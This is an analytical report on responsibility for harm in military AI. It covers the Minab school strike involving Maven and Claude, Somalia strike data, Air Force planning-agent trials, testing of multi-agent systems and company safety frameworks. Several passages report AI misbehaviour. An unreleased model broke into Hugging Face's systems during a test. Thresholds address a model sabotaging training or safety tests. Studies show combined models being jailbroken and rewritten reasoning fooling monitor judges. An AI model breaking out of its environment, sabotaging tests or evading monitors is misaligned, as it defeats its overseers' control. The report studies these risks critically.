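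The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report in September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). This is consistent with planners having targeted the school because of an outdated record. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found that the US had acted recklessly (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission based its finding of recklessness on the failure to verify the target, so the finding would apply whether Maven or a person first proposed the site.

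### The case that people and old data were to blame

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, think the decisive error happened years before the war. Analysts missed changes in the satellite images, and they either missed public information about the school or never added it to the database. Planners choose "deliberate targets" like this base in advance, and military lawyers review the list. Experts told Albergotti that officials would have removed the school from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets.

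On this view, more AI might have saved the school. Software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the new walls and entrance, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The state of the databases supports this account. The Decoder reports that the central one dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that records had gone years without review, though internal rules required one every three to five years. According to Woodcock and Dorsey, the analyst also said leaders considered this level of maintenance acceptable.

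In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof also blames people, though different ones, and identifies the main fault as a bad process for deciding what to strike. After 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but it eliminated their positions under Hegseth. Crootof also describes two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Crootof attributes both to confirmation bias. Neither involved a system like today's Maven, so any risk AI adds comes on top of a risk that already existed.

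This account has two weak points. First, much of what Albergotti's sources say describes how the US normally chooses targets, which is only "likely" what happened at Minab, and the article came out in March, months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings and Bloomberg reported the recommendation from Maven. Second, the claim that AI would have caught the error depends on which AI and which data, because a language model that summarises an outdated record will produce an outdated summary.

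### The case that AI changed the pace and the checking

Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but they argue that it turned that intelligence into strikes faster than people could check it. Maven and the models inside it produce and rank targets quickly, so each person has more decisions to make and less time for each. The results arrive in a polished interface that hides where the information came from and how old it is. People end up approving what the system shows them. The delays that Maven removes look like inefficiency, but they also gave people a chance to have doubts and follow them up.

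Bloomberg's investigation reported that some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, but it did not. They seem to have relied on a check that nobody had built, whereas the duty officer in the evacuation example trusted alerts that a model really had filtered.

CNN's sources support the part of the argument about pace, and Bloomberg's support the part about reliance. Commanders who bypass an explicit warning about old intelligence, as CNN describes, know about the problem and are in a hurry, so the interface isn't lulling them. Both reports could be right about different people in the same headquarters.

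Maven made it possible to strike thousands of targets in four days, but commanders chose that pace, and they might have chosen a fast one with older tools and more staff. Woodcock and Dorsey explain how AI could have let the error through, but they do not compare Minab with a slower campaign, so they do not show that errors became more common per target.

According to Kalinin's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. The division of labour it describes is reasonable, because Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases and a supplier can't easily verify hundreds of thousands of secret records.

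Later changes to Maven weaken the denial a little. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. If engineers could add these features within months, they could probably have added them before the war. But it may be that nobody had asked Palantir for them, and the software may well have worked exactly as its buyers specified, as the protection system at Moerdijk did.

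### Without Maven, without Claude, or with more time

Both accounts agree that the record was wrong and that people approved the strike. They differ in what they imply would have happened if one thing had been different:

| Change | If people and old data were the main cause | If pace and reliance were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| No Maven | Planners probably still strike the site, perhaps later | Planners handle fewer targets and expect no help from software, so someone may check |
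| No Claude | No difference | Little difference if another model does the same work |
| A slower pace | No difference unless someone uses the time to check | A fair chance that commanders act on the warnings |

Without Maven, the school would still have been in the database as a military site. It was also a likely target for the first days of the war, because the facility next to it was naval and President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, The New York Times reported. The navy had not been a priority for the DIA before, which may help explain why nobody had updated the record. With older tools, planners would have prepared fewer strikes, but nobody outside the military knows where this site ranked on the list. Removing Maven would have changed little if the site was near the top, but if it was two-thousandth, the school might have survived the first day and perhaps the rest of the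 war.

The public evidence suggests that removing Claude would have made the least difference. If Claude summarised documents, planners without it would have read the same wrong information more slowly. If it helped to rank targets, the effect of removing it depends on the baseline. Grok was reportedly in the same system, so removing only Claude would be closer to testing a swap between models than to testing planning without a language model.

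A slower pace would have helped only if people had used the time to check. The analyst's note had been in the wrong tool since 2019, and according to The Decoder's summary, people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. More time for that kind of review might not have helped.

A very cheap check might have been enough, though. Suppose that looking up a site on public maps and in business listings takes ten minutes (an invented figure). For 5,000 targets this comes to

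$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 10}{60} \approx 833 \text{ hours}$$

or about 104 eight-hour days. Ten people could finish in a little over two working weeks, while one person would need about five months. Planners had put together much of the target list long before the war, so the check would not have had to wait for the first day or slow it down. On these figures, the cut from ten civilian-harm staff to one could have mattered more than the speed of Maven. The comparison is rough, because those ten people had other work and not every civilian building appears in a listing.

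The military could test the effects of pace and reliance separately. In an exercise, it could take a list of targets and hide among them 100 sites that have changed from military to civilian use. It would randomly assign planning teams to Maven or older tools and to a normal or compressed schedule, then count how many of the hidden sites each team approved. If teams with Maven approved more of them than other teams on the same schedule, the likely problem would be reliance. If all teams approved more under time pressure, the likely problem would be pace. Teams that suspected a trap would check more carefully, so the results would probably understate the failure rate in a real campaign. Even so, the exercise would estimate marginal risk, which no test of Maven's image recognition can do.

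### One cause per incident

Much of the public debate focused on whether AI had mistaken a school for a military target. Albergotti's headline also attributes the error to a single cause, but a human one.

Incident databases have the same difficulty. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, summarises each case in a standard sentence that names who developed an AI system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. For Minab, that sentence would be something like "Palantir and Anthropic developed an AI system deployed by the US military, which harmed schoolchildren". Each name is defensible, but the sentence attributes the harm to the AI system and has no place for the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings or the missing staff. The news reports attached to an entry can supply those details, but anyone who counts entries to see how often AI causes deaths will count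 Minab as one full case.

A strike in Syria shows what such a count would hide. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers going home from work, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*.

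If that account is right, the men would probably have driven past unnoticed without Maven, so the case that AI made the difference is much stronger at Barisha than at Minab. But the model made no error at Barisha. It found a real vehicle, which any test of recall would count as a success, and the mistake was in deciding who was inside.

A database would list Barisha and Minab each as one incident involving Maven. A more informative entry would list the components of the pipeline and state, for each, whether changing it alone would have prevented the harm and how good the evidence is. For Minab, an updated record would almost certainly have prevented the harm. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database probably would have too, as would acting on the warnings. Changing Maven alone would possibly have prevented it, and changing Claude alone probably would not. As with the Tempe crash,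 these judgements are not shares that add up to 100%.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the lawfulness of a strike depends partly on what the commander knew or should have known, and that AI makes it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. A system that logged which records each person saw, and the dates of those records, would help investigators whichever account is correct.

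### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes such errors more common. For that, someone has to compare many strikes. Shabibi tried this for Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Shabibi published the analysis with Airwars and in The Intercept in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures:

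| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose to 3.16 times the earlier number. This is the product of two changes, more strikes and more deaths per strike:

$$\frac{79}{25} = \frac{153}{64} \times \frac{79/153}{25/64} \approx 2.39 \times 1.32$$

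A logarithmic decomposition, which Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks, attributes about three-quarters of the increase in deaths to more strikes and one-quarter to more deaths per strike. If Maven contributed, it may have done so mainly by helping the military find more targets.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. A few very deadly strikes could also account for much of the rise in deaths per strike.

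In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. Loosening that rule could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Part of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of Maven from that of the rule change.

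The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. It adds that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, making it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. A better comparison would need a place where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not introduced, or a list of the strikes in Somalia that used it. Iraq and Syria cannot serve as a control group because Maven was introduced there in the same month.

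Shabibi's article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a more careful claim than its headline. The claim is fair, and it matters because advocates of military AI often promise greater precision. But the same figures don't show that Maven increased harm either.

### What developers' tests leave out

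Companies that build language models test them heavily for their ability to help with weapons, as in the biology trials and the cyber ranges. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker objected to this focus in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argued that the debate about dangerous uses of AI had concentrated on mostly hypothetical cases involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had neglected armed forces' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They also warned that commercial models learn from personal data, which can then help someone find and track people. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems separate from commercial models altogether.

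The Minab strike supports their complaint about priorities. Whether Claude can help a novice grow a virus has no bearing on what it does inside Maven, and people actually died in Minab. Their remedy fits the case less well, because a purpose-built military model reading the same database would have received the same wrong entry.

Adding a test of targeting skill to developers' usual set would not be enough either. A model that correctly summarised 1,000 site records would get full marks even if one of those records wrongly called a school a naval facility. A more useful test would give the model conflicting sources, such as an old database entry and a current business listing, and check whether it reports the conflict. This test would still not show whether the military gives the model access to the listing, or what an officer does with the warning. CNN's sources described officers who already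 had warnings and went ahead.

Developers often can't tell what happens after their model responds. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a user linked to Iran had sought help with targeting. As with the espionage campaign, the company can see the requests to its own model, but it can't see whether anyone acts on an answer or what happens at the location the user asked about. After a refusal, the user may give up or turn to another model.

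Crootof thinks private companies should not be expected to prevent inappropriate military use of AI. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company's product a supply chain risk. The military is in a much better position to check for inappropriate use, since it holds the target records, runs the software and employs the people who approve the strikes.

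## Military planning agents: whether tests of parts hold for the whole

People planned the strike at Minab, and the error was in a database long before they began. The Pentagon now wants AI agents to do more of the planning. Planning is part of command and control, a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Command sets the aim and the starting conditions, and control adjusts them as events unfold.

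In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises that the agents will not select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders will make every decision. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The contractors include Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company.

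Those promises may be hard to keep. Many Pentagon offices are building their own agents, and an intelligence security official from outside the programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The announcement contains no test results, and the closest public evidence comes from the US Air Force.

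### Software against staff officers

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies built planning tools and military crews tried them out. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that the tools made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

DASH 2 covered one step, choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools, and testers then compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds with accuracy "on par" with people's. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general involved in the project said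 that staff had drawn up three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and subtle errors are a problem at that volume. In one case 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and checking each solution for a minute would take an officer 100 hours. In practice an officer would look at only the top few, so it matters whether the tool ranks valid solutions first. The Air Force has not published results on how well the tools rank solutions.

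During DASH 3 in September 2025, American, Canadian and British crews worked on broader problems, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. The best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, who took around 19 minutes (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

That gap almost certainly overstates what the tool would add to a real headquarters. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, put them under time pressure and gave them unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026)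 that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data for its software. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand. Weather was the general's example of what the tools had got wrong in DASH 2.

The 97% is also the score of the best tool out of several, and the Air Force gave no figures for the rest. The top score in a group tends to overstate how good that tool is, because it is partly due to luck. The score also describes the software's own plans. To measure uplift, the Air Force would have to report how many of the plans that officers chose with the tool's help were usable. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

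In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools built by different companies. The first identified and categorised things in the incoming data, the second matched them with available forces, and the third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026) reports that Ohlund said the experiment was proving that a "plug-and-play" approach works, and that one captain's team completed five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. But these early results concern speed. They do not show whether tools that do well separately still produce sound plans when each works from the previous one's output.

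### From a test score to a claim about real use

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how far current tests can justify confidence in systems like these. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts.

They organise the problem as an assurance case, which consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose the claim is that a planning tool gives a headquarters usable plans, and the evidence is the 97% from Las Vegas. The argument then has to give reasons to treat plans for invented problems, made from tidied data, as a guide to plans made from patchy reports about an enemy who is trying to deceive the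 software.

Richard and colleagues think that agents mainly damage the argument. Testers can follow every required procedure and still learn little about the system in use, because established methods rest on eight assumptions that agents weaken:

| Tests assume that | Agents weaken this because |
|---|---|
| behaviour falls into classes, so a few samples can represent each | moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack look like the same kind of order |
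| testers know the inputs in advance | an agent chooses which sources to consult |
| the system's connections are fixed | it can gain tools, databases and subagents after testing |
| repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | a small early variation changes every later step |
| evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | an agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
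| the objective stays fixed | an agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| tests of the parts are a guide to the whole (composability) | each agent works from other agents' output |
| a person can supervise the system | it may act too quickly or opaquely for anyone to step in |

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents work and how public documents describe the tests. They ran no experiments, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

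### Four ways that sound parts make an unsound whole

Engineers usually fix the interface between two components in advance. A brake controller might receive speed as a number between 0 and 250, so a tester can try values across that range. In a team of agents, an orchestrator divides up the task, hands the pieces to subagents and combines their results, largely in ordinary language. A tester can write 1,000 prompts for the subagent that plans strikes, but in use the orchestrator writes the prompts, and it may leave out something the tester always included. Uber's detector and tracker also failed at their interface, but their engineers had a fixed list of labels to test.

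A memory shared by the subagents makes this worse, because the whole team's behaviour can shift at once and someone watching a single agent may not notice.

Richard and colleagues describe four ways a system can fail even though its parts passed their tests. One is emergence, which is behaviour that nobody can trace to a particular component. They cite an experiment with two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. An attacker who combined the two got unsafe output 43% of the time. The attacker combined them deliberately, so the 43% doesn't estimate the failure rate of a planning system, but it does show that testing each model separately can guarantee little about how they behave together.

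In **joint inconsistency**, each output is valid and the outputs contradict each other. Richard and colleagues imagine three subagents that plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, each with different assumptions about timing and the position of forces. With invented details, their plans might look like this:

| Subagent | Plan | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Fuel reaches the northern airfield at hour 36 | Aircraft arrive there on day two |
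| Strikes | Aircraft take off from the northern airfield at hour 24 | Fuel is already there |
| Intelligence | A drone photographs the target at hour 30 | The attack comes later |

Each subagent's plan would pass a test of that subagent alone, but if the plans were carried out together, the attack would begin before the fuel arrived and before anyone had photographed the target.

Suppose that each of three subagents produces sound plans 97% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives a 91% chance that all three plans are sound. If the timings clash in a quarter of those cases, the combined plan is sound only 68% of the time. Testing the subagents separately can't reveal these clashes, because they arise only when the plans are combined. Human staffs catch many such clashes by talking to each other, but the orchestrator replaces those conversations.

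**Propagation** means that an error passes from agent to agent and seems more certain each time. One agent's "possible launcher" could become "launcher" in the next agent's summary and a target in the third's. Whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. An outdated record like the one for the Minab school could be passed along the same way.

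The last route is **configuration**, the way the parts are connected. Richard and colleagues cite work in which the choice of software framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model. A team that changes the framework therefore has a new system to test, even if it keeps every model.

### When the parts belong to different companies

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Neumann and Singh (2026) study the same problem in AI supply chains, where one company provides the model, another hosts it, and a third adds instructions and filters. They call the accumulated interactions a cascade and want auditors to examine it directly as well as test models.

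The main example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to someone in crisis. The employee was only momentarily stressed, but the exchange leads to a formal report at work. A test of the language model would find nothing wrong, since its reply fits the information it received. A test of the finished chatbot would reveal the needless report but not which component to fix.

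Each company can usually see and control only its own part, and Neumann and Singh treat this as a separate problem from the interactions between parts. Publishing a model's weights is of limited help, because the surrounding software can remain closed. Neumann and Singh's argument relies on examples like the chatbot, so it can't be used to estimate how often cascades cause harm.

The military may be better placed than most customers to follow this advice. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the government owns the Air Force's orchestrator, the software that connects competing companies' tools. The orchestrator could presumably record what each tool passes to the next. In the same experiment, testers compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, which means that much of what is needed to measure marginal risk already exists.

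### Why testing the whole may not settle it

Richard and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system, including red teaming the whole team of agents. But the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of agents. Results also vary from run to run, sometimes by more than the effect testers are looking for.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, found this variation by accident. They were testing whether agents do better at customer-service tasks when they can read notes about earlier failures. In the first trial of each task there were no notes yet, so the three set-ups were equivalent and should have done equally well. On 100 tasks, one set-up beat another by 10 percentage points, but the difference was zero when they repeated the comparison. The largest gap, 18 points, was statistically significant, but it became −3 when they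 repeated that comparison.

Seven of ten recently published designs for coordinating agents reported gains smaller than this variation. Richard and colleagues present that as a finding about the seven designs, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy are more careful. The range they measured applies to one model on one benchmark, and it did not carry over to another model and another kind of task. Nobody has repeated the seven designs' own experiments in this way.

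A rough calculation shows what a convincing test would take. Suppose that a new orchestrator raises the share of successful runs from 54%, the rate in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's second trials, to 59%. By the formula from the laboratory trials, again with 90% power, testers need about 1,700 runs of each version. They can save some by giving both versions the same tasks. The number of tasks is then roughly

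$$n = \frac{8.57\,q}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in success rates and $q$ is the share of tasks on which only one version succeeds. Across the two comparisons that came out at 10 points and zero, $q$ averaged 0.29, so a difference of 5 points requires about 1,000 tasks. With 100 tasks, testers could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points.

Software can run 1,000 tasks overnight, but people in DASH 3 needed 19 minutes per problem. At that rate, 1,000 problems would take about 320 hours for each version of a system that includes people.

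### Finding the faulty step

When a run fails, developers want to know where it went wrong, and several groups are trying to automate the search. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. A method's step accuracy is how often it finds that step, and its agent accuracy is how often it names the agent that took it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also gives credit for answers within a set number of steps of the correct one.

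*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes Who&When, a common test set of 184 failed runs, each labelled with its decisive error. On this set, every method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) was markedly worse at finding the step where the error occurred than at naming the agent responsible. Part of the gap arises because a run usually has more steps than agents. In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess names the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. But developers need to know the step to repair anything, so agent accuracy makes these methods look more useful than they are.

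Methods for finding the step and agent at fault in a failed run are improving. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) found the faulty step more often than methods that ask a language model to read the log, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Long runs are still difficult. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling* held up fairly well at finding the step in longer logs but was worse at identifying the agent in some of them.

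The labels have a deeper problem because they rely on each failure having one decisive step. In the fuel and drone example, no subagent made a mistake. Someone labelling that run might blame the orchestrator for not setting a common timetable, or for not noticing the clash when it combined the plans. Both answers are defensible, but a method would lose the point if it chose the one the labeller did not.

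Richard and colleagues describe two techniques that don't require testers to decide who was at fault for a failure. Testers can record everything the agents receive during a run, then replay it with one thing changed to see whether the failure disappears. They can also plant a known error, such as a wrong delivery date, and count how often it reaches the final plan. If 30 of 200 planted errors get through, the propagation rate is 15%, but only for the kinds of error the testers planted.

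### Smaller claims with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this planning system is safe". They think testers could support narrower ones once the methods mature:

- The agent works in a defined role under defined conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already state the roads and weather that a car can handle. An enemy is harder to specify than weather.
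- The steps towards a plan were acceptable, as well as the plan itself. Language models can help to check long logs, but they are easy to mislead. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised such judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.
- Software blocks certain actions unless they meet a rule. This suits "no unit moves without an officer's authorisation" much better than "follow the commander's intent".
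- Results vary within a measured range, which testers establish by repeating the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory.

A rule of the third kind might have caught the clash over fuel. If every subagent had to enter its assumed times and places in fixed fields, ordinary software could compare them. The comparison would not catch a wrong time that all three shared. Richard and colleagues similarly note that checks at each handover can detect malformed content but miss content that is well formed and false.

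They do not assess human supervision, the main safeguard that the Pentagon promises for Agent Network, because that requires experiments on people and a stable baseline for the system's behaviour. A high approval rate would be poor evidence that commanders are really deciding, since officers approve more plans when the plans improve and also when they stop checking them, as the duty officer did. Richard and colleagues suggest recording when officers reject a recommendation, and why.

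Even a well-supported narrow claim can become outdated. In one hypothetical case, an agent tracks ships and passes its account of the situation at sea from one watch officer to the next. It also passes on its earlier inferences without separating them from observations. After a month, it may behave differently from the agent that testers approved, but no rule requires a new test because the software version has not changed.

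They propose that test evidence expire under specified conditions and that a named authority be responsible for whatever uncertainty remains. Adding or replacing one agent would reopen the assessment of the whole team, even if the new agent had passed its own tests. So would a measured change in behaviour. To detect such a change, the operators could keep a frozen copy of the certified system, run it on a sample of the live system's inputs, and compare the results. The copy has to stay frozen because, if it updated itself, it could slowly decline along with the live system and the comparison could miss the change.

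They say the question of how large a change should end an approval is still unresolved. Run-to-run variation limits the choice of threshold because small changes take many runs to detect. If planning agents vary as much as the customer-service agents did, the operators would need about 1,000 paired comparisons to detect a five-percentage-point fall in the share of usable plans. A headquarters that handled ten suitable problems a day would take more than three months to collect them, and the live agent's memory would keep changing during that time.

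## Company thresholds and laws: how much contribution counts

Nobody has settled how large a change in a planning agent should end its approval. Developers face a similar decision before releasing a model, because they must choose how much it may add to a harm before they have to strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. They set these thresholds in public documents called safety frameworks, which also describe what the company will do when a model crosses one. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

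### What the thresholds measure

The frameworks cover only a few kinds of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes them as especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk, rather than just offering an alternative to existing tools that work about as well. Marginal risk therefore helps determine which harms get a threshold.

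The table gives examples from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| A model crosses the threshold if it... | Company | Measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| lets a well-funded team develop a new biological or chemical weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred top specialists | Anthropic | Uplift | The best AI models of 2023 |
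| gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI | Uplift | Tools available in 2021 |
| gives people with low to medium resources enough help with such weapons to add severe expected harm | Google DeepMind | Uplift | No generative AI |
| finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | OpenAI | Standalone capability | None |
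| can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Google DeepMind | Standalone capability | Human researchers |
| could commit sabotage with catastrophic results, given how much people rely on it and what it can access | Anthropic | Capability and place in a system | None |

The weapons thresholds are about uplift, but most of the tests used to apply them don't measure it directly. OpenAI first runs automated tests of skills that serve as proxies for the threshold. If the scores stay below a preset level, an internal advisory group can conclude that the model is under the threshold without any trial involving people. The laboratory trials of novices showed that a model's score can differ greatly from how much the model helps a person.

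The sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends on how much people rely on the model. The same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot but above it when Anthropic's staff use it to train its successor, because it could then tamper with the training or the safety tests.

Google DeepMind also considers the surrounding system when it recommends how well companies should protect a model's weights. It expects models built into researchers' workflows to speed up AI research more than any model would alone. Someone who stole only the weights would get only part of that benefit, so the company sees less reason for the most expensive security at its threshold for accelerating AI research.

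### From a threshold to a release

After a model crosses a threshold, the companies assess the deployed system. OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned release, matches each with safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Google DeepMind does much the same and also considers the size of the release, since a small private one may be far less risky. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards.

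The baseline can change between these two stages. To decide whether a model is dangerous, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare the help it gives with weapons to the help people could get from tools that existed before modern AI. To decide whether its safeguards are good enough, they also consider models that rivals have already released. A model can therefore cross a threshold because it is much more helpful than a search engine, yet need weaker safeguards than it otherwise would because a rival's released model is just as helpful.

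OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a threshold leads to a decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Working with experts, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was released two days after the announcement.

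The release depended on the safeguards. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, initially to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Protection therefore depends heavily on other layers, such as software that watches for abuse across conversations and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

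OpenAI inferred from Astra's abilities that the model's contribution to attacks could be severe, then argued that its safeguards would keep attackers from using those abilities. It did not publish an estimate of the uplift, meaning how much more damage attackers would do with Astra than without it. This approach is quicker than measuring uplift, and assuming a large uplift is probably right for an ability this unusual, but it can't show how much risk remains.

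OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework behind the decision, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### The case for thresholds on the model itself

Developers have good reasons to set thresholds for a model by itself, even though every earlier case counts against judging it that way. One reason is that thousands of companies and individuals will connect a released model to tools and data the developer has never seen, so testing one deployed system would reveal little about the rest.

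A low score on a sufficiently tough test can be evidence about many of the larger systems a model might be part of. If the model can't write a working exploit even with good tools, many attempts and no refusals, it probably can't do so inside someone's product either. OpenAI tests for this worst case with a version of the model that almost never refuses. A high score is less informative because a real system may have safeguards, or users who fail to follow the model's advice.

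A low score doesn't guarantee low risk. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding ways to draw more capability from a model. An attacker can also combine models that are nearly harmless alone.

The argument is stronger for models with published weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer can't recall copies of the weights and by default doesn't see how people use them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is therefore before publication, when it can test only the model.

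Harm can begin before any release, when only the developer has access to the model. According to OpenAI, the model that broke into Hugging Face was taking a cybersecurity test at the time. A threshold that applied only to public products would not have covered it. Evaluating the model alone would also have been insufficient, because the test environment was itself a deployed system, with network connections and monitoring that could fail. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of that equipment, as well as the models' alignment.

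### Six steps to an estimate of marginal risk

Model-level thresholds can start an assessment, but they don't say how much worse off the world would be. Kapoor and Bommasani's team proposed a way to work that out, drawing on computer security. Their paper concerns open models, and one of its two worked examples is sexual images of real people altered without their consent:

1. Identify the threat. Individuals or online groups make such images of people they know or of public figures.
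2. Describe the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. The software runs on ordinary devices, so stopping people from making images is hard, but social media platforms can remove them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Open models that someone has adapted to depict a particular person let non-experts make images that once took skill, and several real cases have caused clear harm.
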